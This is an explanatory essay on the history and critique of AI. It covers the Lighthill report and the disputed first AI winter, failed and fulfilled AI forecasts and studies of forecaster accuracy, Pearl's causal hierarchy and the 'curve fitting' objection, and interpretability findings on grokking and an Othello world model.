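The same year Michie published the poll, the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university research, published a highly critical survey of AI by Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. The Council's head, Brian Flowers, had requested the survey, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a review of it kept in John McCarthy's files. Haigh says the Council wanted to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country.

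Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models that helped scientists study the brain. He opposed the ambitious work that was supposed to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence.

His main technical complaint was the combinatorial explosion. A program with 30 choices at each step has about 590 trillion ways to take ten steps. Searching through possible actions may work on a table with a few toy blocks but soon becomes hopeless in an ordinary room.

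The Council printed Lighthill's survey with comments from four other scientists, including Michie (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973, *Lighthill Report*). Lighthill also debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution, in a debate titled "The general purpose robot is a mirage". According to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, McCarthy later wrote that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning.

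Lighthill had a good case against the programs of 1973, but some of the methods he doubted turned out to be very useful. Maize's *How to fail and be successful* gives the example of A*, a route-finding algorithm from the late 1960s that mapping software still uses.

Popular histories often say that the report ended most AI research in Britain, encouraged American funders to cut back, and so began a first AI winter lasting from about 1974 to 1980. Haigh thinks this winter never happened. He accepts that a few famous American laboratories may have suffered. They had relied on DARPA (formerly ARPA), which Congress barred in 1973 from funding work without a direct military purpose. But Congress acted out of a concern, dating back to the Vietnam War, about the military's power over universities.

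Meanwhile the field kept growing. SIGART, the AI section of the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by the middle of 1978, while the society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Books also mentioned artificial intelligence increasingly often through the decade. Haigh notes that people from the famous laboratories were the most likely to write memoirs, which may be why their bad years are remembered as bad years for the whole field.

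Membership figures make it hard to call the 1970s a collapse, though they measure interest and cannot show that funding held up. Muehlhauser found other historians who disagree about the dates, including Nils Nilsson, who counted roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years. If Haigh is right, the twentieth century had only one broad AI winter, the one that followed expert systems, which weakens the case for a regular cycle of broken promises and winters.

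### Things computers would never do

One early critic, the librarian Mortimer Taube, argued in 1961 that translation takes intuition, because languages don't match word for word, and that computers cannot have intuition. He gave little argument for the claim about computers. People now use machine translation every day, whether or not it involves intuition.

Stuart Armstrong, who studies AI forecasts, summed up Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report for the RAND Corporation in a talk as a claim that AI had nearly reached its limit. Muehlhauser read the original and found Dreyfus largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. However, Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. His claims about those methods have held up, but neural networks running on digital computers now do many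 of the things he called impossible.

Both optimists and skeptics about AI made wrong predictions about chess. In 1968 the Scottish player David Levy bet McCarthy and Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 and first lost a match to a computer in 1989. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter wrongly guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and so would do more than play chess. Deep Blue reached that level of play but could only play chess.

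After Deep Blue's victory, sceptics turned to Go, which has far more possible moves at each turn than chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the game, told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years or even longer before a computer beat humans at Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Hut was looking at programs that a bright beginner could beat after a few months of practice. Unlike those programs, AlphaGo learned from human games and from playing against itself.

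Mathematicians have generally avoided predicting when their hardest problems would be solved. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date, because it would take a new insight. They added that its age suggested it would probably not be solved soon. AI proved it in November 2026. Their point about insight still holds, since nobody in 2012 could have known that date, but a problem's age is evidently a poor guide to how long AI will take to solve it.

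Gary Marcus has been unusually willing to put dates on his predictions and bet money on them. His 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared eight months before ChatGPT, and its headline looks wrong in hindsight. But the essay was partly about reliability, and models still produce false information. Some of his predictions with specific dates have been more accurate. At the start of 2025 he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year, and most experts would say he was right, though Chen and colleagues would disagree.

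Two of Gary Marcus's predictions are still unsettled. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029, but Musk did not accept. In late 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. One of the tasks is to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose into a form that a computer can check. By late 2026 AI systems had done this for some research-level results, but the list also includes writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

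### Recent forecasts that have come due

Recent forecasts are often about particular jobs or kinds of work, which makes them easier to check than forecasts of "general intelligence". The table includes the best-known optimistic forecasts whose dates have arrived. Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so both had commercial reasons to sound confident, though that does not make them wrong.

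| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Missed for the job as a whole |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human "probably next year, within two years" | April 2026 | Missed, in most experts' view |
| Amodei, October 2024 | "Powerful AI" "could come as early as 2026" | None, strictly | Partly realised, for example in mathematics |
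| Altman, January 2025 | "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | 2025 | Partly met, mainly in programming |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Met in some teams, missed for software in general |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may be writing "essentially all of the code" in 12 months | March 2026 | Missed for software in general |

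Hinton also said that people should stop training radiologists, though he allowed that it might take ten years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train radiologists. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only analyzing images. That narrower claim was much closer to the truth, because programs now match specialists at reading some kinds of scan. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures and advise other doctors.

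Amodei's prediction about code is hard to judge because he did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies Anthropic worked with. Someone who took "the code" to mean all the world's software would have judged it wrong then.

His other forecast, about "powerful AI", was hard to prove wrong because he said only that it "could" come by 2026 and might take much longer. He described a system smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most relevant fields. AI has now done one of the things he gave as an example, proving unsolved theorems.

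### How the forecasts went wrong

Many forecasters correctly predicted what machines would do but not when. Simon thought chess would take ten years, but it took 40. Hut thought Go would take a hundred years, and it took 19. Such errors are evidence about how well people judge the pace of research, not about whether machines can have the ability in question.

Other forecasters assumed that progress would come from the methods they already knew. Simon and Newell expected their symbol-manipulating programs to become general, and Lenat expected the same of hand-written knowledge. But the systems that now translate and write essays learned to do so from data. Sceptics made the same mistake when they concluded that no computer would ever do what existing programs could not.

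Many people also assumed that a computer with one impressive ability would have the others too. Feigenbaum recalled that early AI researchers had hoped for this from chess. Hofstadter was much more sceptical about chess programs, but he also thought that a program would need general intelligence to beat the best human players. Both were wrong because a computer can play chess using methods that are no use for anything else. Hinton made a similar but smaller assumption, that a system able to read scans could do a radiologist's job. AI can therefore pass a particular test, as forecast, without having the general ability that the forecaster thought the test measured.

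### How accurate are forecasters in general?

Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Two experts' dates often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the theory that people predict AI will arrive at about the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

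Armstrong and Sotala's paper is best known for finding that experts' predictions are no different from amateurs', but that finding was a mistake. Grace (2016) found, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on, say, a model or a philosophical argument, but they had used it to identify who was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, among others, were counted as both experts and amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

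Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. This difference would make sense if people who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it. The data were very sparse, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that failed predictions look just like all the others, and inferred that recent ones were probably no better. AI Impacts explains that this does not follow, because failed predictions are bound to lean towards short ones. By 2012, a prediction made in 2000 could have failed only if it gave a date within 12 years. The paper still shows that predictions disagree widely and that dates about 20 years away are popular, and it has a good explanation for both. Experts do best when they make the same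 kind of judgement repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, and no one forecasting AGI has had that chance.

Researchers who study forecasts can also exaggerate them. In the talk mentioned earlier, Armstrong said that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting were "basically predicting AGI or near-AGI" after a few months of work. The organisers' proposal promised only "a significant advance" on one or more problems over a summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), a follow-up to the 2012 paper, examined Dartmouth and four other cases in more detail.

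Later researchers addressed the lack of feedback by asking about near-term milestones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were specialists in the subjects covered, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting many kinds of events. By 2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to what happened in AI.

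| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The same people expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

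The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, each with a million-dollar prize. The proof came a year after the report. If spread evenly over the 15 years, the forecast probability for the first year would have been only about 4%, though the early proof does not make the 60% forecast wrong.

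In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Assuming AGI did arrive this century, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' even-odds date is somewhat later than 2050, because it includes the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

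The panel also estimated the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Even if the panel underestimated progress in software, its date of 2050 for AGI could still be right, because its definition covers every desk job, including those where progress is hard to measure. The 2022 tournament does not help decide whether that date is too late, because the participants who did best on its short-term questions did not lean towards any particular view of the long-term risks. Accuracy about the next few years therefore gave little indication of who would be right about the next few decades.

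## Is machine learning only curve fitting, and does that rule out intelligence?

Machine learning, including large language models, is curve fitting in a precise mathematical sense. But "curve fitting" describes how developers choose a model's numbers, not what the finished model can do, so it does not by itself rule out intelligence. The critics' best argument relies on a theorem about cause and effect, which shows that a learner with only passive observations usually cannot work out what would happen if somebody intervened. The theorem also applies to human learners, however, and language models learn from more than passive observations.

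### Least squares and next-token prediction

The classic form of regression is the method of least squares. Given some data points (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a function f with adjustable parameters θ, it chooses the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

Each term is the squared gap between a known value and the function's output. Squaring stops positive and negative gaps from cancelling out and makes one large gap count more than several small ones.

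A language model fits text instead of points, and its outputs are probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). The first stage of training chooses θ to minimise

−Σ log p(next token | all the tokens before it; θ)

summed over every position in the training text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the total. If it gave only 0.01, the position adds 4.6. Suppose "the cat sat on the" occurs ten times in the training text, followed seven times by "mat" and three times by "sofa". For those ten positions, the total is smallest when the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.7 and "sofa" 0.3, which are simply the observed frequencies.

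Statisticians have long used the same formula in logistic regression, a method for predicting which of several categories something belongs to. The last layer of a typical language model is a logistic regression with one category for each token. The earlier layers calculate its inputs, and training adjusts those layers too, whereas in an ordinary logistic regression a person chooses the inputs, such as a patient's age and weight. Training a model to predict the next token means looking for the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Least squares does the same, provided that the errors follow a bell curve.

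Critics are right to call machine learning curve fitting, but a language model cannot predict text just by storing frequencies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten tokens, and almost none of them occur in any training text. To give sensible probabilities for the next token after a sentence nobody has written before, the model has to calculate them from what it learned from other text. The training formula scores the model's predictions but does not specify how to calculate them.

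### Outside the range of the data

A fitted function can be accurate near its data and badly wrong elsewhere. Take three points on the curve y = x², at x = 0, 1 and 2. The least-squares line through them is y = 2x − 1/3.

| x | True value, x² | Line's value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 9 | 5.67 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 100 | 19.67 | 80.33 |

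Between 0 and 2 the line is off by at most 0.67, but at x = 10 it is off by about 80. Thousands more points between 0 and 2 would hardly change this.

The error here comes from using a straight line, though, not from fitting itself. If the function can also include a multiple of x², least squares finds y = x² exactly, and its predictions are right everywhere, including at x = 10. Even more flexibility can make the predictions worse again. The function x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2) also passes through all three points, but it gives 820 at x = 10 instead of 100. Extrapolation therefore depends on which functions a method can represent and which it favours among those that fit the data. A critic of neural networks has to show that they favour the wrong functions.

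Marcus ran an experiment in 1997 that seemed to show this, and he returned to it twenty years later in *Deep Learning*. He trained small networks to output whatever binary number they received, but used only even numbers as examples. The networks copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, returning 14 when given 15, for instance. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so no training example required a final 1. "Copy every digit" and "copy every digit except the last, then write 0" fit the examples equally well. A person would assume the first rule, but the networks behaved according to the second.

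Adding more layers did not help, and Marcus concluded that networks can fill gaps between their examples but cannot go beyond them. He thought many of deep learning's other weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, could be seen as extensions of this problem. The experiment is convincing for the networks he used, which had separate weights for each digit and so learned nothing about the last digit from the others. A network that used the same weights for every digit would not have this problem. Marcus notes that convolution, which shares weights across an image, solves a similar problem by letting a network recognise an object wherever it appears. His networks failed for much the same reason as the straight line, because their design did not suit the task.

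### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl's objection is more fundamental, because it would apply even to a function that fitted its data perfectly. Pearl won the Turing Award in 2011, largely for Bayesian networks, which made it practical for computers to reason with probabilities. He came to think that probabilities were not enough, because an equation relating two things cannot show whether one causes the other. For example, a falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause a storm.

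Pearl (2018), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts questions into three levels.

| Level | Typical question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does seeing X tell me about Y? | Are people who buy toothpaste more likely to buy floss? |
| Intervention | What happens to Y if I do X? | What will happen if we double the price? |
| Counterfactual | What would Y have been if X had been different? | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

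Records of past sales are enough to answer the question about floss but not the one about price, because a shop may have raised its prices only when demand was high. Pearl writes the probability of y after an intervention as P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that somebody sets X to x, overriding whatever normally determines it. This can be very different from P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases in which X happened to be x.

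Pearl argues that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. In 2018 he saw deep learning as fitting functions to observations, which would keep it at the first level however large the networks became. Changing the training goal would not help either if the new goal concerned only the observed data. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, he dismissed deep learning's achievements as curve fitting, but also said he was "very impressed", because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

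### Two models with the same data

Two simple models with coins prove Pearl's central point. In the first, X is a fair coin, and Y copies X 90% of the time and shows the opposite the rest of the time. In the second, there is a hidden fair coin. X always matches the hidden coin, and Y copies the hidden coin 90% of the time, so X has no effect on Y. Both models produce the same data:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
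|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 45% | 5% |
| X = 1 | 5% | 45% |

Now suppose somebody intervenes and sets X to 1. In the first model, Y copies X as usual, so Y is 1 with probability 0.9. In the second, Y still copies the hidden coin, so Y is 1 with probability 0.5.

A learner that sees only pairs of X and Y gets the same data in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both. An answer of 0.9 is right for the first model but badly wrong for the second, and a compromise of 0.7 is wrong for both. More pairs or a bigger network would not help.

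A similar gap separates interventions from counterfactuals. In a drug trial, half the patients might recover with the drug and half might recover without it. The drug may do nothing, or there may be two equally common types of patient, one that recovers only with the drug and one that recovers only without it. Both possibilities would produce the same trial results. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway in the first case, and would not have in the second. No trial can settle which is true, because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient.

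*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. The theorem concerns structural causal models, which represent a situation with a function for each variable that sets its value from other variables and from chance factors outside the model. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a fixed value. The theorem states that, for almost all such models, data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at a higher level. Here "almost all" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero among all possible models.

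They also give an example of how observations can mislead. Among patients who take a certain drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Yet if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. This is because a quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. Nearly all of them also have high blood pressure, and doctors prescribe the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients, but most of them would have survived without it, and it kills everyone else.

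### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out most causal conclusions from observations alone, but it allows conclusions from observations combined with assumptions. Suppose the hospital in the drug example had also recorded which patients were resistant. Its records would show these survival rates:

| | Share of patients | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 25% | 100% | 70% |
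| Not resistant | 75% | 0% | 30% |

Averaging over the two groups gives 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 0% = 25% with the drug, and 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30% = 40% without it. These are the correct answers, found without running a trial. The calculation works only if resistance is the sole reason that treated and untreated patients differed in their chances. The records can't confirm that, so somebody has to know it or assume it. Pearl points out that deep learning is very good at estimating the probabilities such a calculation needs.

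A learner can also get data from interventions. Reinforcement learning provides such data, which is why Bareinboim and colleagues place it at the second level. If a learner could set X to 1 twenty times in the coin example, Y would come up 1 about 18 times in the first model and about 10 times in the second, so the learner could soon distinguish the two models.

Text is another source, because people often write about interventions. Medical journals report trials, and repair manuals explain what happens when you replace a part. We could add one sentence to the coin data: "When the experimenter set X to 1, Y came up 1 about half the time." A learner that can use this sentence can answer the question, even if its developers trained it only by fitting a function to text.

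The theorem applies to people as well as machines. A person who could only watch the coins would be just as stuck as a neural network. People get past this limit by experimenting, asking others and bringing in assumptions from elsewhere, so to compare the two fairly we have to ask how far machines can do the same.

### Pearl's view since ChatGPT

Pearl accepted the point about text in an interview with his co-author Dana Mackenzie, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023). He said ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof, because he had not considered that the training text might itself contain causal information. He said the restrictions between the levels "do not hold anymore because the data is text".

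Pearl had tried ChatGPT on a puzzle from the 2018 book he co-wrote. In the puzzle, a captain signals to a firing squad of two soldiers, both fire, and the prisoner dies. Would the prisoner be alive if the first soldier had not fired? ChatGPT began with remarks about the dangers of shooting people. After several prompts, it gave what Pearl called an "A+ answer": the second soldier would have fired anyway, so the prisoner would still be dead.

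This is a counterfactual question, from the top level of Pearl's hierarchy. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, and predicted that it would need the same coaching again for a problem with the same structure about, say, inoculations. That prediction about behaviour does not hold for current models, which answer simple puzzles like this in new settings without coaching. But they could in principle do so without anything like a causal model, so his claim about the inner workings needs a different kind of evidence.

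A causality researcher interviewed on Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast had a similar surprise. He expected to stump ChatGPT easily because it had learned only from observations. He asked whether smoking causes lung cancer, and it answered yes. He thought this might be too well known, so he asked whether lung cancer causes smoking, and it answered no. But many texts explain that smoking causes cancer and not the reverse, so the answers fit Pearl's new explanation that the models draw on what people have written.

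Pearl was also less dismissive of reinforcement learning, which he put at "level one and three-fourths". A program that has played many games of chess can learn that one move works better than another, he said, but can infer nothing about a third move it has not tried. This is true of a program that keeps a separate score for each move, but a neural network can score a move it has never tried, based on its experience of similar positions. It takes experiments to tell how good those scores are.

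In January 2026 he still thought language models would not become AGI just by getting bigger. In a podcast interview, Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), he said the models summarise accounts of the world that people have already written. With medical treatments, for example, they learn from doctors' interpretations of hospital data instead of working out the causes from the data. He called language models a step, but said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. He also saw no theoretical barrier to machines that could dominate humanity, so his doubts are only about the current method.

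That August, 网易's *图灵奖得主Judea Pearl：理解因果的模型才能走向AGI* (2026), a Chinese report on another long interview, described Pearl's proposed solution. He wants to combine language models with explicit causal models and let machines explore their surroundings, as babies do.

Pearl has therefore stopped arguing that a system trained on text can't answer causal questions, and now argues that its answers are second-hand. Most human knowledge of causes is second-hand too. Very few people who know that smoking causes cancer have studied the evidence. But second-hand knowledge is a serious limitation where nobody has yet worked out the causes, because there is no explanation to read. A machine would then have to experiment, or reason from what it knows about similar cases, as a scientist would.

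### Marcus and Darwiche in 2018

Marcus's *Deep Learning*, published in the same year as Pearl's remark about curve fitting, lists ten limits of the method. He called deep learning "just a statistical technique", good for classifying things when data is plentiful and new cases resemble the old ones. He qualified the limits in most of his headings with "thus far". Several of his examples are good tests of how much has changed.

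| Weakness in 2018 | Marcus's example | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a concept from a definition | A "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 | Overtaken. Models can use a new word as soon as somebody defines it. |
| Common-sense questions | Can you make a salad out of a polyester shirt? | Overtaken for everyday questions like this |
| Inferences that depend on sentence structure | "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" | Overtaken |
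| Open-ended practical problems | How to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes | Overtaken, at least for giving advice |
| Learning from little data | Seven-month-old infants pick up an abstract pattern in two minutes | Partly overtaken. Models can learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only after training on vast amounts of text. |
| Transparency | Networks have millions of parameters without meaningful labels | Still largely true |
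| Reliability | A network took a parking sign covered in stickers for a full refrigerator | Still partly true. Models are much better at recognising images but still make things up. |

Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer common-sense questions with deep learning. He took such questions as a sign that "entirely different sorts of tools" were needed alongside it. That was wrong for questions like his, because neural networks learned to answer them from text. But he had a point about combining methods. Many current systems let a language model run programs or look things up, which is similar in spirit to his proposal to join neural networks with older, symbol-manipulating AI.

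He also argued that understanding language could not be a matter of sorting things into categories, because the number of possible sentences and meanings is unlimited. Next-token prediction avoids this obstacle by repeating an ordinary classification step. Each time, the model chooses one token from a fixed list, and the resulting sequence can be a sentence that nobody has written before.

Adnan Darwiche, a colleague of Pearl's at the University of California, Los Angeles, made a different argument in 2018. He contrasted systems that reason with a model of the world with systems that only fit a function from inputs to outputs. In one of his examples, blowing air into a balloon raises a lever resting on top. A function fitted to measurements can predict the lever's height from the amount of air, but it can't predict what happens if somebody pinches the balloon. A person who understands how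 the device works can predict that without having seen it happen.

Darwiche accepted that a function can capture any behaviour, intelligent or not, since behaviour consists of turning what a system senses into what it does. He considered it an open question whether the functions for human-level thinking were small enough to store and run, and whether anyone could find them from data. He thought neural networks had so far managed only tasks that barely reached the level of many animals' abilities, noting that eagles see better than any artificial vision system and that dogs respond to speech.

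That comparison is now out of date, since no animal can write a computer program or prove a theorem. Darwiche also said that machine translation was useful for getting the gist of a web page but could fail badly on unfamiliar text such as poetry, and this has largely changed too. He asked good questions about size and data, and so far fitted functions have done far more than he or most of his colleagues expected. The balloon example is still a valid objection to a function fitted only to amounts of air and lever heights, but it is a weaker objection to a language model, whose training text includes a lot about balloons and pinching.

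### "It's just a next-token predictor"

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, examine the argument that a language model cannot think because it is "just X". They call this "Justaism", a word they take from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They object that people who argue this way often fail to say which ability the models are supposed to lack.

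A simple training goal can produce a complex system. The most common version of the curve-fitting objection, that a language model is just a next-token predictor, therefore doesn't show that the model is simple. Hussain and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, human beings are "just next-child producers". Evolution simply favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet it produced brains that can do mathematics.

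Multiplication shows the difference between a training goal and the procedure that training produces. Suppose a network has to predict the digits that follow problems such as "4,817 × 2,936 =". There are 81 million problems of this kind, with two four-digit numbers. The network could reduce its error by memorising the answers in its training data, by learning rough rules about first and last digits, or by developing a procedure that carries out the multiplication. The training goal is the same in all three cases, but only the last procedure would get every new problem right. Researchers have to test the network on new problems or look inside it to find out which one it has learned.

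The comparison with evolution has limits, some of which Hussain and colleagues acknowledge. Our ancestors competed with one another for resources in a world that was arguably richer than a collection of online text. Evolution also produced bacteria, which reproduce very successfully without doing any mathematics. So the comparison shows that a simple goal can lead to thinking, but it gives no reason to believe that next-token prediction has done so.

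The label "next-token predictor" also leaves out the later stages of training, which often reward a model for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. In the work Hussain and colleagues cite, the first stage used most of the data and computing power, but the finished model was no longer just the best available predictor of internet text.

A second version of the argument is that a language model is just a machine. In its strongest form, the argument defines thinking as something only humans can do. That definition is consistent, but it turns a question about what machines can do into a decision about how to use a word. Hussain and colleagues compare the argument to the old reluctance to attribute emotions or self-awareness to animals, which researchers gradually gave up because the concepts proved useful.

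Their criticism of people who doubt that language models think does not extend to researchers who identify particular failures, or to philosophers and linguists who argue that handling the form of language is different from understanding its meaning. They also do not claim to have shown that the models think.

### What remains of the critics' case

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) gives a more developed version of the "just" argument. It describes a language model's output as a random walk through a network of tokens, in which each step depends on probabilities learned from text. It argues that the models have learned how language behaves but not what the world is like, and that making them bigger only produces a better approximation of the same function.

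The random walk is a fair description of how a model produces text, but it does not support such a strong conclusion. The probabilities at each step depend on everything written so far, and the description leaves out how the model calculates them. One could describe a person dictating a letter in the same way, as having a certain probability of saying each possible next word. A description of a model's output cannot show whether its calculations include some representation of the world.

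Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a stronger argument about truth. Training on next-token prediction rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not the text is accurate. If 70% of the passages on some subject repeat a popular myth, a perfect predictor will repeat it about 70% of the time. We should therefore expect this kind of training to produce fluent falsehoods, and a larger model could become better at imitating them. Later training can reduce the problem by rewarding correct answers, but this works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

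The critics are also right that success on familiar cases does not guarantee success on unfamiliar ones. The straight line through y = x² fits well near the points used to draw it but is far off at x = 10, and a high score on test questions that resemble the training data could likewise be misleading. This is a reason to test models on cases far from their training data, but it does not show that they will fail those tests.

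## What do trained models learn beyond the patterns in their data?

Some trained models learn general procedures that work on cases that were not in their training data. Others make excellent predictions using methods that fail when the task changes, and many combine the two. Researchers can tell these apart most easily in small models trained on one artificial task, because they already know the correct procedure and can look for it.

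### An exact method for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 = 126 wraps around to 13. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, with answers but no explanation of the rule.

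The network soon got every training sum right but most other sums wrong, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The team then worked out how the network was adding. It converts each number into an angle, as if turning the hand of a clock, and uses standard trigonometry to combine the two turns. It then gives each possible answer c a score based on

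cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This equals 1 when c is correct and is smaller for every other answer. The number k sets how far the hand turns for each unit. A single k would give some wrong answers scores very close to 1. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn. The network therefore uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

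When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's calculations, its accuracy fell to chance. Removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. This is strong evidence that the network uses the method, which nobody had programmed into it.

The network developed the method gradually while it still relied on memorised answers. Its accuracy on new sums jumped only when training removed those answers. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, caused the removal, and the jump did not occur without a penalty of this kind.

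Later research has supported and extended the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of models, describes an explanation in which memorising and general solutions compete, and weight decay favours the more efficient one. This explanation led to the correct prediction that a network could also lose its general solution after learning it. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that other researchers found some networks add by a different method, called "Pizza" to distinguish it from the "Clock" method.

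*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". Whether "understanding" is the right word or not, the experiment shows that fitting a function to examples can produce an exact general rule. But the test sums were new combinations of numbers that also appeared in the training data. The network cannot accept 114 as an input, so the experiment could not test whether the rule holds for numbers outside that range.

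### A model that kept track of an Othello board

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played. The model was given no picture of the board and no rules, and its only task was to predict the next move.

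In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

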